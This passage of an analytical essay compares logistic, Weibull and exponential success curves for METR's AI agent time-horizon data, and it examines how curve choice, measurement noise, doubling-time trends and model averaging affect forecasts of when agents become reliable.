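METR has 31 tasks of eight hours or more. If each took ten hours and the agent attempted it once, they would add 1.7 to the expected difference. The 66 single-step tasks would add another 0.8 if each took 14 seconds. The total of 2.5 is weak evidence, even though the calculation assumes that one of the curves is exactly right, and it is about the same if the Weibull is the true curve. It is also an overestimate, because an analyst would refit the wrong curve to the data, which would bring it closer to the right one. Repeated attempts at each task would add only a little if their results mostly agreed. We should therefore expect a near-tie from a dataset this size, whichever curve is true.

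Statisticians have long had the same difficulty with other curves for yes-or-no data. Economists often choose between the logistic and the probit, a similar S-curve based on the normal distribution. *Choosing Between Logit and Probit Models* (Giles, 2016) describes a method that Chambers and Cox published in 1967. They assumed each curve in turn and looked for the test most likely to reject it if the other was true. In their simulations, the tests needed fairly large samples to have much chance of rejecting the wrong curve. Giles calls the available tools "only modestly effective".

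Adding easy tasks would in principle help distinguish the curves, because they predict different failure rates on those tasks. But Hamilton estimates that detecting a difference between failure rates of around 0.01% would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, preferably independent. He adds that short tasks differ in kind from long ones, so the curve that fits short tasks best might still be wrong about long ones.

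A single broken task could also decide the comparison. On a three-second task, the one-hour agent fails 0.27% of the time under the logistic and 0.98% under the Weibull, so each failure shifts the difference in 2 ln L by about 2.5 towards the Weibull. Suppose the task's answer key is wrong and all eight of the agent's attempts are marked as failures. If the analyst counts these as independent, the shift is 20, which is very strong evidence on Kass and Raftery's scale. Cancelling it would take about 1,400 successes on other three-second tasks. Refitting would reduce the shift, since both curves would become flatter, but a lead for either curve still means little until someone has checked the failures behind it.

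Barry found that dropping all the single-step tasks changed METR's horizons by less than 10%. This is reassuring about the horizons but much weaker evidence about the choice of curve, because a few surprising results can reverse a close BIC comparison while barely moving the 50% point.

### Predicting tasks left out of the fit

Cross-validation does not require choosing a value for n. The analyst fits a curve to part of the data and scores its predictions for the rest, so a curve with too many parameters gets a worse score for predicting badly.

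In his note for METR, Barry fitted the curve without one agent's attempts at one task family, then used the fit to predict the omitted results. He repeated this for every agent and task family. He left out whole families because tasks within a family are often too similar for a fair test. He scored the predictions by both squared error and likelihood.

The logistic with one slope for all agents did best on both scores. The Weibull did about as well as the ordinary logistic, the logistic with a reliability ceiling, and a locally smoothed curve with no fixed formula. Estimating a separate slope for each agent apparently adds more noise than useful information. This is consistent with Hilton's advice in *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* to keep to two-parameter curves because the data were probably too noisy for curves with more parameters.

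But the result doesn't favor the logistic over the Weibull, because Barry tried a shared slope for the logistic without trying a shared κ for the Weibull. The Weibull might have improved just as much.

In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian published a stricter test than Barry's. When Barry left out a family for one agent, the shared slope could still draw on other agents' attempts at the same tasks. Nguyen and Fithian instead split the 79 families into five groups and predicted each group, for all 26 agents, from fits to the other four. The shared slope still beat METR's usual logistic on 11 of their 12 measures.

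Those measures combine four scores with three ways of weighting the tasks. Two of the scores are the same kinds that Barry used. The other two test the 50% and 80% horizons directly. For the 80% horizon, a failure on a task shorter than the horizon costs 0.8 and a success on a longer task costs 0.2. A horizon that is too long therefore collects many expensive failures, and one that is too short collects many cheap successes. (In practice, they average the score over nearby success rates to reduce noise.)

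Nguyen and Fithian then compared the shared-slope logistic with two models of their own. The first replaces the straight line relating difficulty to log human time with a flexible curve, or spline, shared by all agents. The second also allows for differences in difficulty between tasks and families, and for the tendency of repeated attempts to agree. Both had better average scores than the shared-slope logistic on all 12 measures. Barry's splines hadn't done as well, probably because he fitted a separate one for each agent.

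The improvement comes largely from the stretch between 2 and 30 minutes where difficulty barely rises. None of the three formulas can fall, level off and then fall again. BIC can't reveal this problem because it only ranks the candidate curves against each other. If both of Hamilton's candidates have the wrong shape in the middle, a slightly better BIC for either could mean only that it passes closer to the flat stretch for that agent.

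The improvement matters little for forecasts about the strongest agents, whose splines nearly match the logistic. It was clearest at success rates above about 40%, but forecasts about very long tasks often concern much lower rates. Predicting left-out tasks tests a curve only at the task lengths METR already has, and Nguyen and Fithian warn that the relationship between time and difficulty could flatten or steepen again beyond 30 hours.

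### Errors in human times

All these comparisons treat the human times as exact, but errors in those times can produce results that look like the tail of either curve. If METR records a two-hour task as taking ten minutes, an agent that fails it appears to have failed an easy task, which favors the Weibull. If METR records a five-hour task as taking twenty hours, an agent that passes it appears to have succeeded far beyond its horizon, which favors the logistic.

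Barry tried to estimate how much these errors affect the horizons. He couldn't remove the noise, so he added more and refitted the curves to 200 altered datasets at each of several noise levels. He then extrapolated the trend back to estimate the horizon with no noise. The table shows his results for Claude Opus 4.6. The uncorrected figures are calculated from the percentage changes he reports.

| Curve | 50% horizon, uncorrected | 50% horizon, corrected | 80% horizon, corrected |
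|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 11.9 hours | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Logistic with ceiling | 11.2 hours | 7 h 4 min | 1 h 25 min |
| Logistic with shared slope | 8.4 hours | 7 h 51 min | 1 h 30 min |
| Weibull | 11.2 hours | 6 h 49 min | 1 h 14 min |

Barry observes that the correction brings the methods closer together. The longest 50% horizon is 1.4 times the shortest before the correction and 1.15 times after it, mostly because the shared-slope logistic started much lower and hardly moved. The gap between the ordinary logistic and the Weibull grows slightly, from about 7% to 12%, but that is only 49 minutes, while the correction takes more than four hours off both estimates. With only METR's private tasks, the corrected horizons are 5 hours 20 minutes for the logistic and 5 hours 13 minutes for the Weibull. At the 50% point, errors in the human times affect the estimated horizon far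 more than the choice between these two curves.

The correction is very uncertain. When Barry added about as much noise as he thinks the data already contain, Opus 4.6's horizon rose by between 0% and 150%. He thinks the true correction could be a reduction of anywhere from 0% to 60%. As a simpler check, he capped every task at eight hours, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10% to 15%.

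The method also assumes that the recorded times scatter around each task's true time, which makes sense when METR times one person who may be unusually fast or slow. When the recorded time is a rounded guess, the true times may instead scatter around it. For example, METR counts every RE-Bench problem as eight hours, though some presumably take longer than others. Zhao, who used Barry's noise model to correct estimates of the within-task shape, notes that the correction would go too far if the errors were of the second kind. The same concern applies to the horizons.

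Barry's table compares horizons but not how well the corrected curves fit, so it doesn't show whether the logistic or the Weibull would have the higher likelihood if METR knew every task's true length.

### How to use a tie

The logistic and the Weibull fit equally well, so a forecaster has no reason based on fit to prefer either within the range where METR has plenty of data. Their predictions there are so close that the choice hardly matters. Sharing a slope between agents, or using Nguyen and Fithian's splines for weaker agents, would improve predictions in that range more.

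Outside that range, the tie gives no reason to prefer either curve. A Bayes factor near 1 leaves the odds between two models almost unchanged, so a forecaster who already thought the Weibull twice as likely as the logistic has no reason to change that view. Ord's slight preference for the Weibull is therefore compatible with the logistic's slightly better fit. A forecaster who turns BIC scores into weights for averaging the curves has to assume that they were equally probable before seeing the data, because the tie doesn't establish this.

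Models that fit the data about equally well can still give very different estimates. Kass and Raftery cite a study of whether pupils in Irish vocational schools dropped out earlier than similar pupils in other schools. Several formulas for turning a pupil's circumstances into a probability fitted about equally well but gave very different estimates of the effect. The logistic and the Weibull similarly turn human time into a probability. They too disagree widely about the 99% horizon, and neither Hamilton's BIC scores nor Barry's cross-validation shows which is closer.

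## How far the choice of curve moves the forecast

A company planning to use agents wants to know when it can leave one alone with a day's work. To estimate that date, a forecaster needs both a success curve and the trend in the 50% horizon. The calculation is short if the horizon doubles at a steady pace and the curve keeps its shape as agents improve.

### A constant delay

Let c be the horizon at the desired success rate as a fraction of the 50% horizon. At 99% success, c is 1/69 for the exponential curve. For the one-hour agent's other two curves, it is about 1/250 (logistic, β = 0.83) and 1/1,160 (Weibull, κ = 0.6). An agent reaches the desired success rate on tasks of length T when its 50% horizon reaches T/c. If the horizon is h₀ today and doubles every D months, the wait in months is

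D · log₂(T / (c · h₀))

Two curves with fractions c₁ and c₂ therefore give dates that differ by

D · log₂(c₁ / c₂)

T and h₀ cancel out, so the delay between two curves is the same for eight-minute tasks as for eight-month ones and doesn't depend on how good today's agents are.

This example assumes a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the longest METR considers reliable on TH1.1, and a doubling time of 3.6 months. The goal is a 99% success rate on eight-hour tasks.

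| Curve | 50% horizon needed | Doublings from 16 hours | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 550 hours | 5.1 | 18 months |
| Logistic, β = 0.83 | 2,000 hours | 7.0 | 25 months |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 9,300 hours | 9.2 | 33 months |

A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year. Under the logistic curve, an agent becomes 99% reliable at a day's work only when it has a 50% chance of completing a year-long project, and under the Weibull curve that project would have to be more than four years long.

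If the company accepted 80% success on the same tasks, the waits would be about two, five and six months, and the gap between the exponential and the Weibull would be about four months instead of 15.

All three waits also depend on the assumption that agents can get arbitrarily close to perfect. Multiplying the logistic by 0.995, as Barry did for METR, caps it at 0.995 and lengthens its wait from 25 months to 29. With a ceiling of 0.99, the wait would never end.

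### Rare successes

The curves fall in a different order if the concern is that an agent might occasionally complete a very long task. The next table gives the waits for 2,000-hour tasks, about a year of work for one person, again starting from a 16-hour horizon that doubles every 3.6 months.

| Success rate on 2,000-hour tasks | Exponential | Logistic | Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 months | 25 months | 25 months |
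| 10% | 19 months | 11 months | 15 months |
| 1% | 15 months | Already reached | 9 months |

The exponential curve gives the earliest date for dependable work but the latest date for rare successes. The curves differ even more for today's agent, whose chance of completing a year-long task is one in 56 under the logistic, about one in 280,000 under the Weibull, and effectively zero under the exponential.

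The choice of curve therefore affects whether agents become risky before they become useful. Under the exponential, an agent becomes 99% reliable at a day's work at about the same time as it reaches a one-in-ten chance of completing a year's work. Under the logistic, it reaches that one-in-ten chance 14 months before it becomes 99% reliable at a day's work, and under the Weibull, 18 months before. An evaluator who waits for agents to become dependable before testing them on very long tasks could be more than a year late.

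The logistic's estimate for long tasks also depends heavily on results for short ones. The curve is symmetric on a logarithmic scale, so its 1% horizon is as many doublings above the 50% horizon as its 99% horizon is below it.

When Barry removed Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes, β rose from about 0.6 to about 0.9. For an agent with a 16-hour horizon, that increase in β would cut the predicted chance of completing a year-long task from 5% to 1.3%, even though the agent's performance on long tasks had not changed.

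A fixed success rate may also be the wrong target, since people fail more often on longer tasks too. The LessWrong post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues that METR's trends probably understate progress towards human-level performance for this reason. On the Weibull curve for people, with κ = 0.37 and 50% success at an hour and a half, people would complete about 28% of eight-hour tasks. An agent with a 16-hour horizon would complete a larger share under all three curves, so a forecaster who only wants to know when agents match METR's human testers hardly needs to choose between them. The post concedes that METR needs better data on people, and its estimated date for human-level performance moved from early to late 2026 when it assumed a stronger human baseline.

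### Four trends that fit equally well

These waits all assume a constant doubling time. In February 2026, Jonas Moss tested that assumption in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*. He fitted the same test-theory model four times, each time with a different formula for how agents' ability grows with release date.

Ability in this model is on the same scale as the logarithm of human time, so Moss's "linear" trend has a constant doubling time. METR calls that an exponential trend, and the linear trend it rejected adds a fixed number of minutes per month. Moss's quadratic trend accelerates, and his saturating trend levels off. His power law can accelerate or slow down, but it accelerates on METR's data.

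All four fit about equally well. Their scores for predicting left-out results differed by at most about six points, and their predicted probabilities were similarly accurate. The table gives Moss's average dates for reaching a 50% success rate, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Trend | One-month tasks | 125-year tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
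| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

Moss uses 125 years because he associates it with the AI Futures Project's threshold for an AI that automates coding. The linear and quadratic dates are ten months apart for one-month tasks and 31 months apart for 125-year tasks. The intervals are too narrow, as Moss says, because he treats METR's human times as exact. He seems to count a month as about 730 calendar hours. Using about 170 working hours instead would make the linear dates about nine months earlier.

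Moss tried a fifth trend in which the horizon becomes infinite on a particular date. Fitting it barely changed the range of dates he had assumed beforehand, so the data contain almost no information about whether such a date exists.

METR's Thomas Kwa objected that METR has data going back to GPT-2 in 2019, and that the more complicated trends seemed unlikely to fit the early AI models. He guessed that a linear trend and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best. Moss then added the older data and found that the scores were even closer, within about three points of each other. But the combined data have a visible kink shortly before Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which a single smooth trend fits poorly. Moss prefers to forecast from the recent data alone.

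The refit addresses Kwa's claim about fit, but the kink weakens the case for the accelerating trends. If progress sped up only once, around 2024, a forecaster should use the new speed and has no reason to expect it to keep rising. Fitting a quadratic to data from around the kink can make that one change look like steady acceleration.

METR has a separate objection to saturating trends. It sees no evidence that growth is slowing. Before any slowdown, an S-curve looks just like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data can change the estimated ceiling enormously. This is a good reason not to trust any particular ceiling, but it doesn't rule one out.

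Moss's dates for 80% success offer a check on the constant-delay formula. His two 80% horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one for a task of average difficulty and one for a random task, differ by a factor of 26, or 4.7 doublings. At his doubling time of 4.3 months, the formula predicts a 20-month delay between them.

| Trend | Delay for one-month tasks | Delay for 125-year tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 20 months | 20 months |
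| Power law | 14 months | 12 months |
| Quadratic | 11 months | 10 months |

The linear trend gives exactly the predicted delay at both lengths. The accelerating trends give a shorter delay, which shrinks further as the doublings speed up. Moss summarizes the effect on timelines as no more than about a year, which is about right for the accelerating trends but too low for the linear one.

### The trend in late 2026

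The doubling time depends on where the trend line starts. METR estimates 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The last estimate is based on the fewest models, and METR gives no interval for it.

Kinniment and colleagues published METR's latest update on 20 November 2026, using a suite with longer tasks. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. Starting from a 40-hour horizon instead of a 16-hour one would shorten each wait for 99% success on eight-hour tasks in the example by almost five months, to 14, 20 and 28 months, but would leave the gaps between the curves unchanged.

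Forecasts made at the start of 2026 predicted too little growth. In January the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Cotra raised her median forecast to 24 hours in case growth had sped up, with an 80th percentile of around 40. By November the frontier had reached a working week, or about 40 hours, although METR had changed its tasks in between. A forecast based on the long-run trend was therefore about one doubling too low in less than a year.

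Errors in the human times seem to have little effect on the doubling time. In ErnestScribbler's November 2026 check, the doubling time moved by less than 10%, while the intervals for individual horizons widened by 14%. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

At 3.6 months per doubling, an increase of that size brings dates forward by one to two months. A systematic error of a factor of 2.3, which ErnestScribbler considered, would move dates by a little over four months in either direction, less than the gap between any two of the curves at 99%.

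ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, the recorded times for those tasks are too short relative to those for the easier tasks. METR would then have underestimated the best agents' horizons and overestimated the doubling time. METR would have to release more data on its testers to settle this.

A steady doubling time does not necessarily mean steady progress, because Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely rises as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes. The trend since 2023 starts with GPT-4, at about four minutes, so it includes most of these easy doublings. On this evidence, keeping the same pace beyond 30 minutes requires ability to improve faster than before.

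Ability may be improving faster, at least at one company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on eleven weeks of work inside the company, concludes that Anthropic's models are probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

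The main measurement is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Since October 2025 the score has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including all developers' models gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration.

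Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The index also isn't a time horizon. If each point on it corresponds to the same number of doublings, growth 1.4 times as fast would shorten a doubling time of 131 days to 94, somewhat shorter than the 3.6 months (110 days) reported for METR's update. Halving the 3.6 months to allow for the acceleration would count some of it twice, because the update already includes recent models.

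The acceleration could also continue if better models speed up the research that produces the next ones. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. The doubling time would then keep shrinking, and a calculation that assumes a constant delay would give dates that are too late.

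Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on benchmarks are much too fast for real work. He compares horizons extrapolated from models' scores on the Epoch index with figures OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is five doublings, or a delay of 18 months at the current pace. That is longer than the largest gap between the curves in the example. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted, so the delay may be lengthening.

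Part of that difference may come from the tasks, some of which critics say may be impossible. If a fifth of a company's jobs were impossible as written, no agent would have an 80% horizon. Still, for a company forecasting its own use of agents, whether its work resembles METR's tasks probably matters more than which curve fits them best.

### Comparing the two choices

The curve determines how many times an agent's time horizon must double, and the trend determines how long each doubling takes. For 50% success, every curve requires the same number of doublings from a given starting horizon, so the choice of curve matters only through its effect on the estimate of today's horizon. The trend therefore accounts for nearly all of the disagreement between forecasts. Barry's alternative curves lowered recent agents' 50% horizons by up to 35%, which delays the forecast dates by about two months.

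At 99% success, the choice of curve and the choice of doubling time both matter. The next table shows the wait until agents reach 99% success on eight-hour tasks, starting from a 16-hour horizon, for each of the doubling times above.

| Doubling time | Exponential | Logistic | Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 15 months | 20 months | 27 months |
| 3.6 months | 18 months | 25 months | 33 months |
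| 131 days | 22 months | 30 months | 39 months |
| 196 days | 33 months | 45 months | 59 months |

For a forecaster who trusts the recent trend, the choice of curve matters more than the exact doubling time. At 3.6 months per doubling, changing the curve moves the date by up to 15 months, while raising the doubling time from 89 to 131 days moves it by 7 to 13 months, depending on the curve. For a forecaster who thinks progress might return to its long-run pace, uncertainty about the trend matters more, because it moves the date by 18 to 33 months.

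Task length also affects whether the choice of curve or the choice of trend matters more. At 99% success, the exponential and Weibull forecasts are 4.1 doublings apart, about 17 months at Moss's pace, for tasks of any length. The gap between a steady and an accelerating trend grows with the number of doublings needed. For 125-year tasks, that gap is already 31 months at 50% success, so the trend matters more than the curve even at 99%.

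If growth accelerates, the curves' forecast dates also move closer together. If the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the waits for 99% success on eight-hour tasks become 15, 19 and 22 months. The gap between the exponential and the Weibull falls from 15 months to seven, although the curves are still the same number of doublings apart.

### If the shape changes as agents improve

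So far β and κ have stayed fixed. If they change, the date depends on their values when the agent reaches the goal.

| Shape on arrival | Wait for 99% on eight-hour tasks |
|---|---|
| Logistic, β = 0.6 | 36 months |
| Logistic, β = 0.83 | 25 months |
| Logistic, β = 1.2 | 16 months |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 33 months |
| Weibull, κ = 0.9 | 21 months |

A moderate change in β therefore matters more than switching from the logistic to the Weibull, which delays the forecast by eight months in the original example. Horizons at very high success rates are especially sensitive to β. If β falls from 0.83 to 0.74 while the 50% horizon doubles, the 99% horizon doesn't grow, while the 80% horizon grows by about 60%.

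METR's published results contain a hint of such a fall. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's original horizons for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, which implies a β of 0.81. Zhao's fit to the newer TH1.1 data also gives about 0.8 for GPT-5, but only about 0.6 for Claude Opus 4.6. Taken literally, these fits imply that the 50% horizon more than tripled from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6, while the 99% horizon fell from roughly 40 seconds to 20.

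Opus 4.6 seems unlikely to be less reliable than GPT-5 on easy tasks. Excluding its failures on tasks under 15 minutes raises its 99% horizon to three to four minutes, far above GPT-5's 40 seconds, though the same exclusion might also raise GPT-5's estimate. METR's data are consistent with its expectation that the 99% horizon keeps pace with the 50% horizon, but they don't establish that the 99% horizon grew at all between these two models.

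## Whether to average the models

A forecaster who can't tell which curve is right can average the predictions of all the plausible ones. *Bayesian model averaging* (Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues, 1999) gives the standard argument for doing this. Analysts usually select one model and proceed as if it had generated the data. Their intervals allow for errors in the model's parameters but not for the possibility that the model is wrong, so the results look more certain than they are, and decisions based on them are riskier than they seem.

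For *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR often had only a model's overall score on a benchmark. That score can't determine both a horizon and a slope, so METR assumed the average slope from its original tasks, equivalent to a β of about 0.87. This simplification was reasonable and introduces little error into estimates of the 50% horizon. But anyone who used the same curve to find the 99% horizon of an agent whose 50% horizon is one hour would get 18 seconds, with nothing to indicate that a Weibull curve with κ = 0.6 gives three seconds.

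Hamilton finds the Weibull model a more natural explanation of how agents fail, but he recommends being agnostic about long tasks because the data can't distinguish between the models. Averaging the models' predictions gives a single forecast that reflects this uncertainty, provided the forecaster can choose the weights.

### Weights from the fit

Bayesian model averaging weights each curve by its probability of being the true one, given the data. The predicted chance of success on a task of human time t is

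S(t) = w₁S₁(t) + w₂S₂(t) + w₃S₃(t)

where the weights w add up to 1. Each weight is proportional to the curve's prior probability multiplied by its average likelihood over all its possible parameter values. BIC gives a shortcut:

weight ∝ prior probability × exp(−BIC/2)

Hamilton's comparison was a tie, so weighting the models by their posterior probabilities mostly returns the forecaster's prior weights. Even if the logistic's BIC were 1 lower than the Weibull's, prior weights of 67% on the Weibull and 33% on the logistic would only become 55% and 45%.

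If two models have equal prior weights, a BIC difference of 1 changes the weights to 62% and 38%. If an analyst inflates the difference to 8 by treating repeated attempts as independent, the weights become 98% and 2%.

Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, point out another weakness. Suppose a parameter probably lies between −1 and 1, and the analyst gives it a bell-shaped prior with a standard deviation of 10. Widening the prior to 100 or 1,000 barely affects the estimate, but it divides the model's posterior probability by roughly 10 or 100. When BIC counts every run, it implies a very wide prior on κ, which penalizes the Weibull in the same way.

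### Stacking

Yao and colleagues prefer a method called stacking, which chooses the weights that make the mixture predict best. The analyst fits every model with one observation left out, records the probability each model gives to that observation, and repeats this for all the observations. The stacking weights are the ones that maximize

Σ log(w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃)

where the sum is over observations and each p is one model's probability for the result left out of its fit.

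Bayesian model averaging and stacking behave differently when none of the models is true. Yao and colleagues drew data from a bell curve centered on 3.4 and used eight candidate models, bell curves centered on the whole numbers from 1 to 8. As the data accumulated, Bayesian model averaging put all its weight on the curve centered on 3, the closest candidate. Stacking kept a mixture and predicted new data better, except in very small samples.

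On METR's tasks, an analyst would have to leave out whole task families, as Barry did in his cross-validation. More seriously, the logistic and the Weibull differ so little over most of the measured range that many weightings of the two would score almost equally well.

In the earlier example with 31 ten-hour tasks and 66 fourteen-second tasks, the score barely changes with the weights. If the logistic with β = 0.83 is exactly right, giving it all the weight instead of splitting the weight equally with the Weibull would raise the expected sum of log probabilities by only about 0.3. That is equivalent to making the observed results 1.3 times as likely. Chance could easily produce a larger difference in favor of the wrong curve.

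### The one-hour agent, averaged

With equal weights on the three curves, the one-hour agent looks like this:

| | Logistic | Weibull | Exponential | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% horizon | 14 seconds | 3 seconds | 52 seconds | 10 seconds |
| 80% horizon | 11 minutes | 9 minutes | 19 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 50% horizon | 60 minutes | 60 minutes | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Success on a 10-hour task | 13% | 6% | 0.1% | 6% |
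| Success on a 100-hour task | 2.1% | 0.002% | Effectively zero | 0.7% |

The last column gives the horizons from a curve that averages the models' success rates at each task length. On a ten-second task, the failure rate is 0.7% under the logistic, 2.0% under the Weibull and 0.2% under the exponential, so the average is just under 1%. The Weibull accounts for about two thirds of that average.

At 100 hours, the other two curves contribute so little that the average is about one third of the logistic's 2.1%, or 0.7%. A forecaster who gave the logistic a weight of 10% would get 0.2%, and one who gave it 90% would get 1.9%. For both very short and very long tasks, the curve with the fattest tail at that end determines the average, unless its weight is tiny. Averaging therefore gives relatively cautious estimates both for a manager worried about failures on short tasks and for an evaluator worried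 about successes on very long ones.

A third is probably too much weight to give the exponential, since Hamilton's κ was below 1 for every model. Leaving the exponential out of the average lowers the 99% horizon from ten seconds to six and raises the chance of completing a 100-hour task from 0.7% to 1.1%.

### Success rates, horizons or dates

A forecaster could instead average the three 99% horizons, which gives 23 seconds, or average the dates on which each curve predicts agents will reach some goal. The next table compares these methods for an agent whose 50% horizon is 16 hours and doubles every 3.6 months.

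| What the forecaster averages | Wait for 99% success on 8-hour tasks | Wait for 1% success on 2,000-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Success rates | 27 months | 3 months |
| Horizons | 23 months | 2 months |
| Dates | 26 months | 7 months |

The differences arise because horizons and dates aren't proportional to success rates. An average of horizons depends most on the longest one, which comes from the exponential model at 99% success and from the logistic model at 1%. Each date depends on the logarithm of a horizon, so averaging dates is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the horizons, which gives a single long horizon less weight.

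Only the first row gives the predicted chance that an agent completes a particular task. The average date shows when the agent will reach the goal on average across the three accounts. Neither row gives the date by which the agent will probably have reached the goal, which depends on the three separate dates and their weights. For 99% success on eight-hour tasks, those dates are 18, 25 and 33 months away, so with equal weights there is a two-in-three chance that agents will reach the goal within 25 months.

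### The case against averaging

At any task length, the average of the curves lies between their highest and lowest predictions, so no choice of weights can make it correct if the truth is outside that range. All three curves approach 100% success as tasks get shorter. If agents fail one task in 100 however short it is, as people may do, every average of these curves will be wrong about the 99% horizon. The forecaster would have to add a curve with a ceiling below 100%, and averaging would not reveal that this curve was missing.

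Averaging can also give too much weight to similar models. When Yao and colleagues added copies of the bell curve centered on 4 to their set of models, Bayesian model averaging with equal prior weights gave that curve more total weight with each copy, and the predictions got worse. Stacking was unaffected, apart from numerical noise. Suppose a forecaster gave equal weight to each of METR's usual curve and the seven alternatives in Barry's note that use a formula. The logistic would get five-eighths of the total weight because Barry had tried several ways of fitting it, which is no evidence that it is more likely to be true.

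The three-curve average has a milder form of this problem, because the exponential is a special case of the Weibull. Giving half the weight to the logistic and a quarter to each of the others lengthens the 99% horizon only from ten seconds to eleven, but it raises the predicted success rate on 100-hour tasks by half, to 1.1%.

The average can also predict an outcome that none of the models predicts. Suppose the one-hour agent attempts 1,000 different 100-hour tasks. The average predicts seven successes, while the logistic predicts 21 and the other two curves predict almost certainly none. Treating each task as an independent 0.7% chance gives a 0.08% chance of no successes at all. With equal weights on the three curves, that chance is 66%. The 0.7% can still serve as a forecast for one task, but it misleads when the results of many tasks are treated as independent, because the same curve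 would be right or wrong about all of them.

### One wider family

Yao and colleagues would rather not average at all if the analyst can build one larger model that includes the candidates as special cases. For the logistic and the Weibull, such a model needs just one extra parameter, a:

S = (1 + (t/s)^k / a)^(−a)

Setting a to 1 gives the logistic, with k as its slope β and s as its 50% horizon. As a grows without limit, the formula approaches exp(−(t/s)^k), the Weibull, which in turn becomes the exponential when k = 1. Solving for the horizon at success rate p gives

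t = s · (a · (p^(−1/a) − 1))^(1/k)

Zhao's model, in which a hidden difficulty multiplies a Weibull hazard, gives exactly this family's formula if the difficulty follows a gamma distribution (a flexible distribution over positive numbers) with mean 1 and variance 1/a. Difficulty varies a lot in the logistic case and not at all in the Weibull case. As with the logistic, a good fit wouldn't prove that Zhao's model is right.

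It also comes close to the curve Kwa wanted, one that could bend separately at the top and the bottom. The failure rate is proportional to t^k on very short tasks, and the success rate is proportional to t^(−ak) on very long ones, so changing a changes the exponent at the long end but not at the short end. The table shows four members of the family, all with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and the same steepness at that point.

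| a | k | 99% horizon | Success on a 10-hour task | Success on a 100-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logistic) | 0.83 | 14 seconds | 13% | 2.1% |
| 2 | 0.71 | 7 seconds | 10% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 0.64 | 4 seconds | 8% | 0.1% |
| No limit (Weibull) | 0.60 | 3 seconds | 6% | 0.002% |

The curve with a = 2 is an actual candidate, and it happens to predict 0.7% on a 100-hour task. The three-curve average is also 0.7%, but only as a compromise between 2.1% and practically nothing.

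The wider family includes all the curves between the logistic and the Weibull, but METR's data barely distinguish a = 1 from an a that grows without limit, so they will hardly determine a value in between. The result will therefore depend on the forecaster's prior for a, much as an average depends on the prior weights of the models. Yao and colleagues suggest an informative prior to keep such a model stable. Every curve in the family still approaches 100% on short tasks, so the family doesn't allow for a possible ceiling below that.

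### The same curves in medicine

Health economists have long extrapolated these curves. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides which treatments the health service in England should pay for, and it needs estimates of how long patients will live, but trials usually end well before most patients have died. According to *Comparing current and emerging practice models for the extrapolation of survival data*, cancer appraisals had an average of 2.9 years of evidence and extrapolated it to 25.2 years.

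Gallacher, Kimani and Stallard (2020), in *Extrapolating Parametric Survival Models in Health Technology Assessment*, tested whether fit statistics identify the right curve. They fitted three curves to data from each of four cancer trials: an exponential, a Weibull and the more flexible generalised gamma. They treated each fitted curve as the truth in turn, which gave 12 scenarios. For each scenario, they simulated 10,000 trials, cut them off when the real trial had ended, and fitted eight kinds of curve. They then compared each estimate of average survival, up to a limit of 15 to 52 years, with the true value.

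In the scenarios based on a trial of pembrolizumab, a log-logistic curve (METR's logistic) overestimated average survival by 114% when the true curve was a Weibull. In a trial of pertuzumab, only 7% of patients had a recurrence or died during follow-up. When the true curve in the scenarios based on that trial was a Weibull, the Weibull had the best BIC in just 1% of simulations. The curve with the best BIC came within 10% of the true average survival 25% of the time, while always using the Weibull would have done so 60% of the time.

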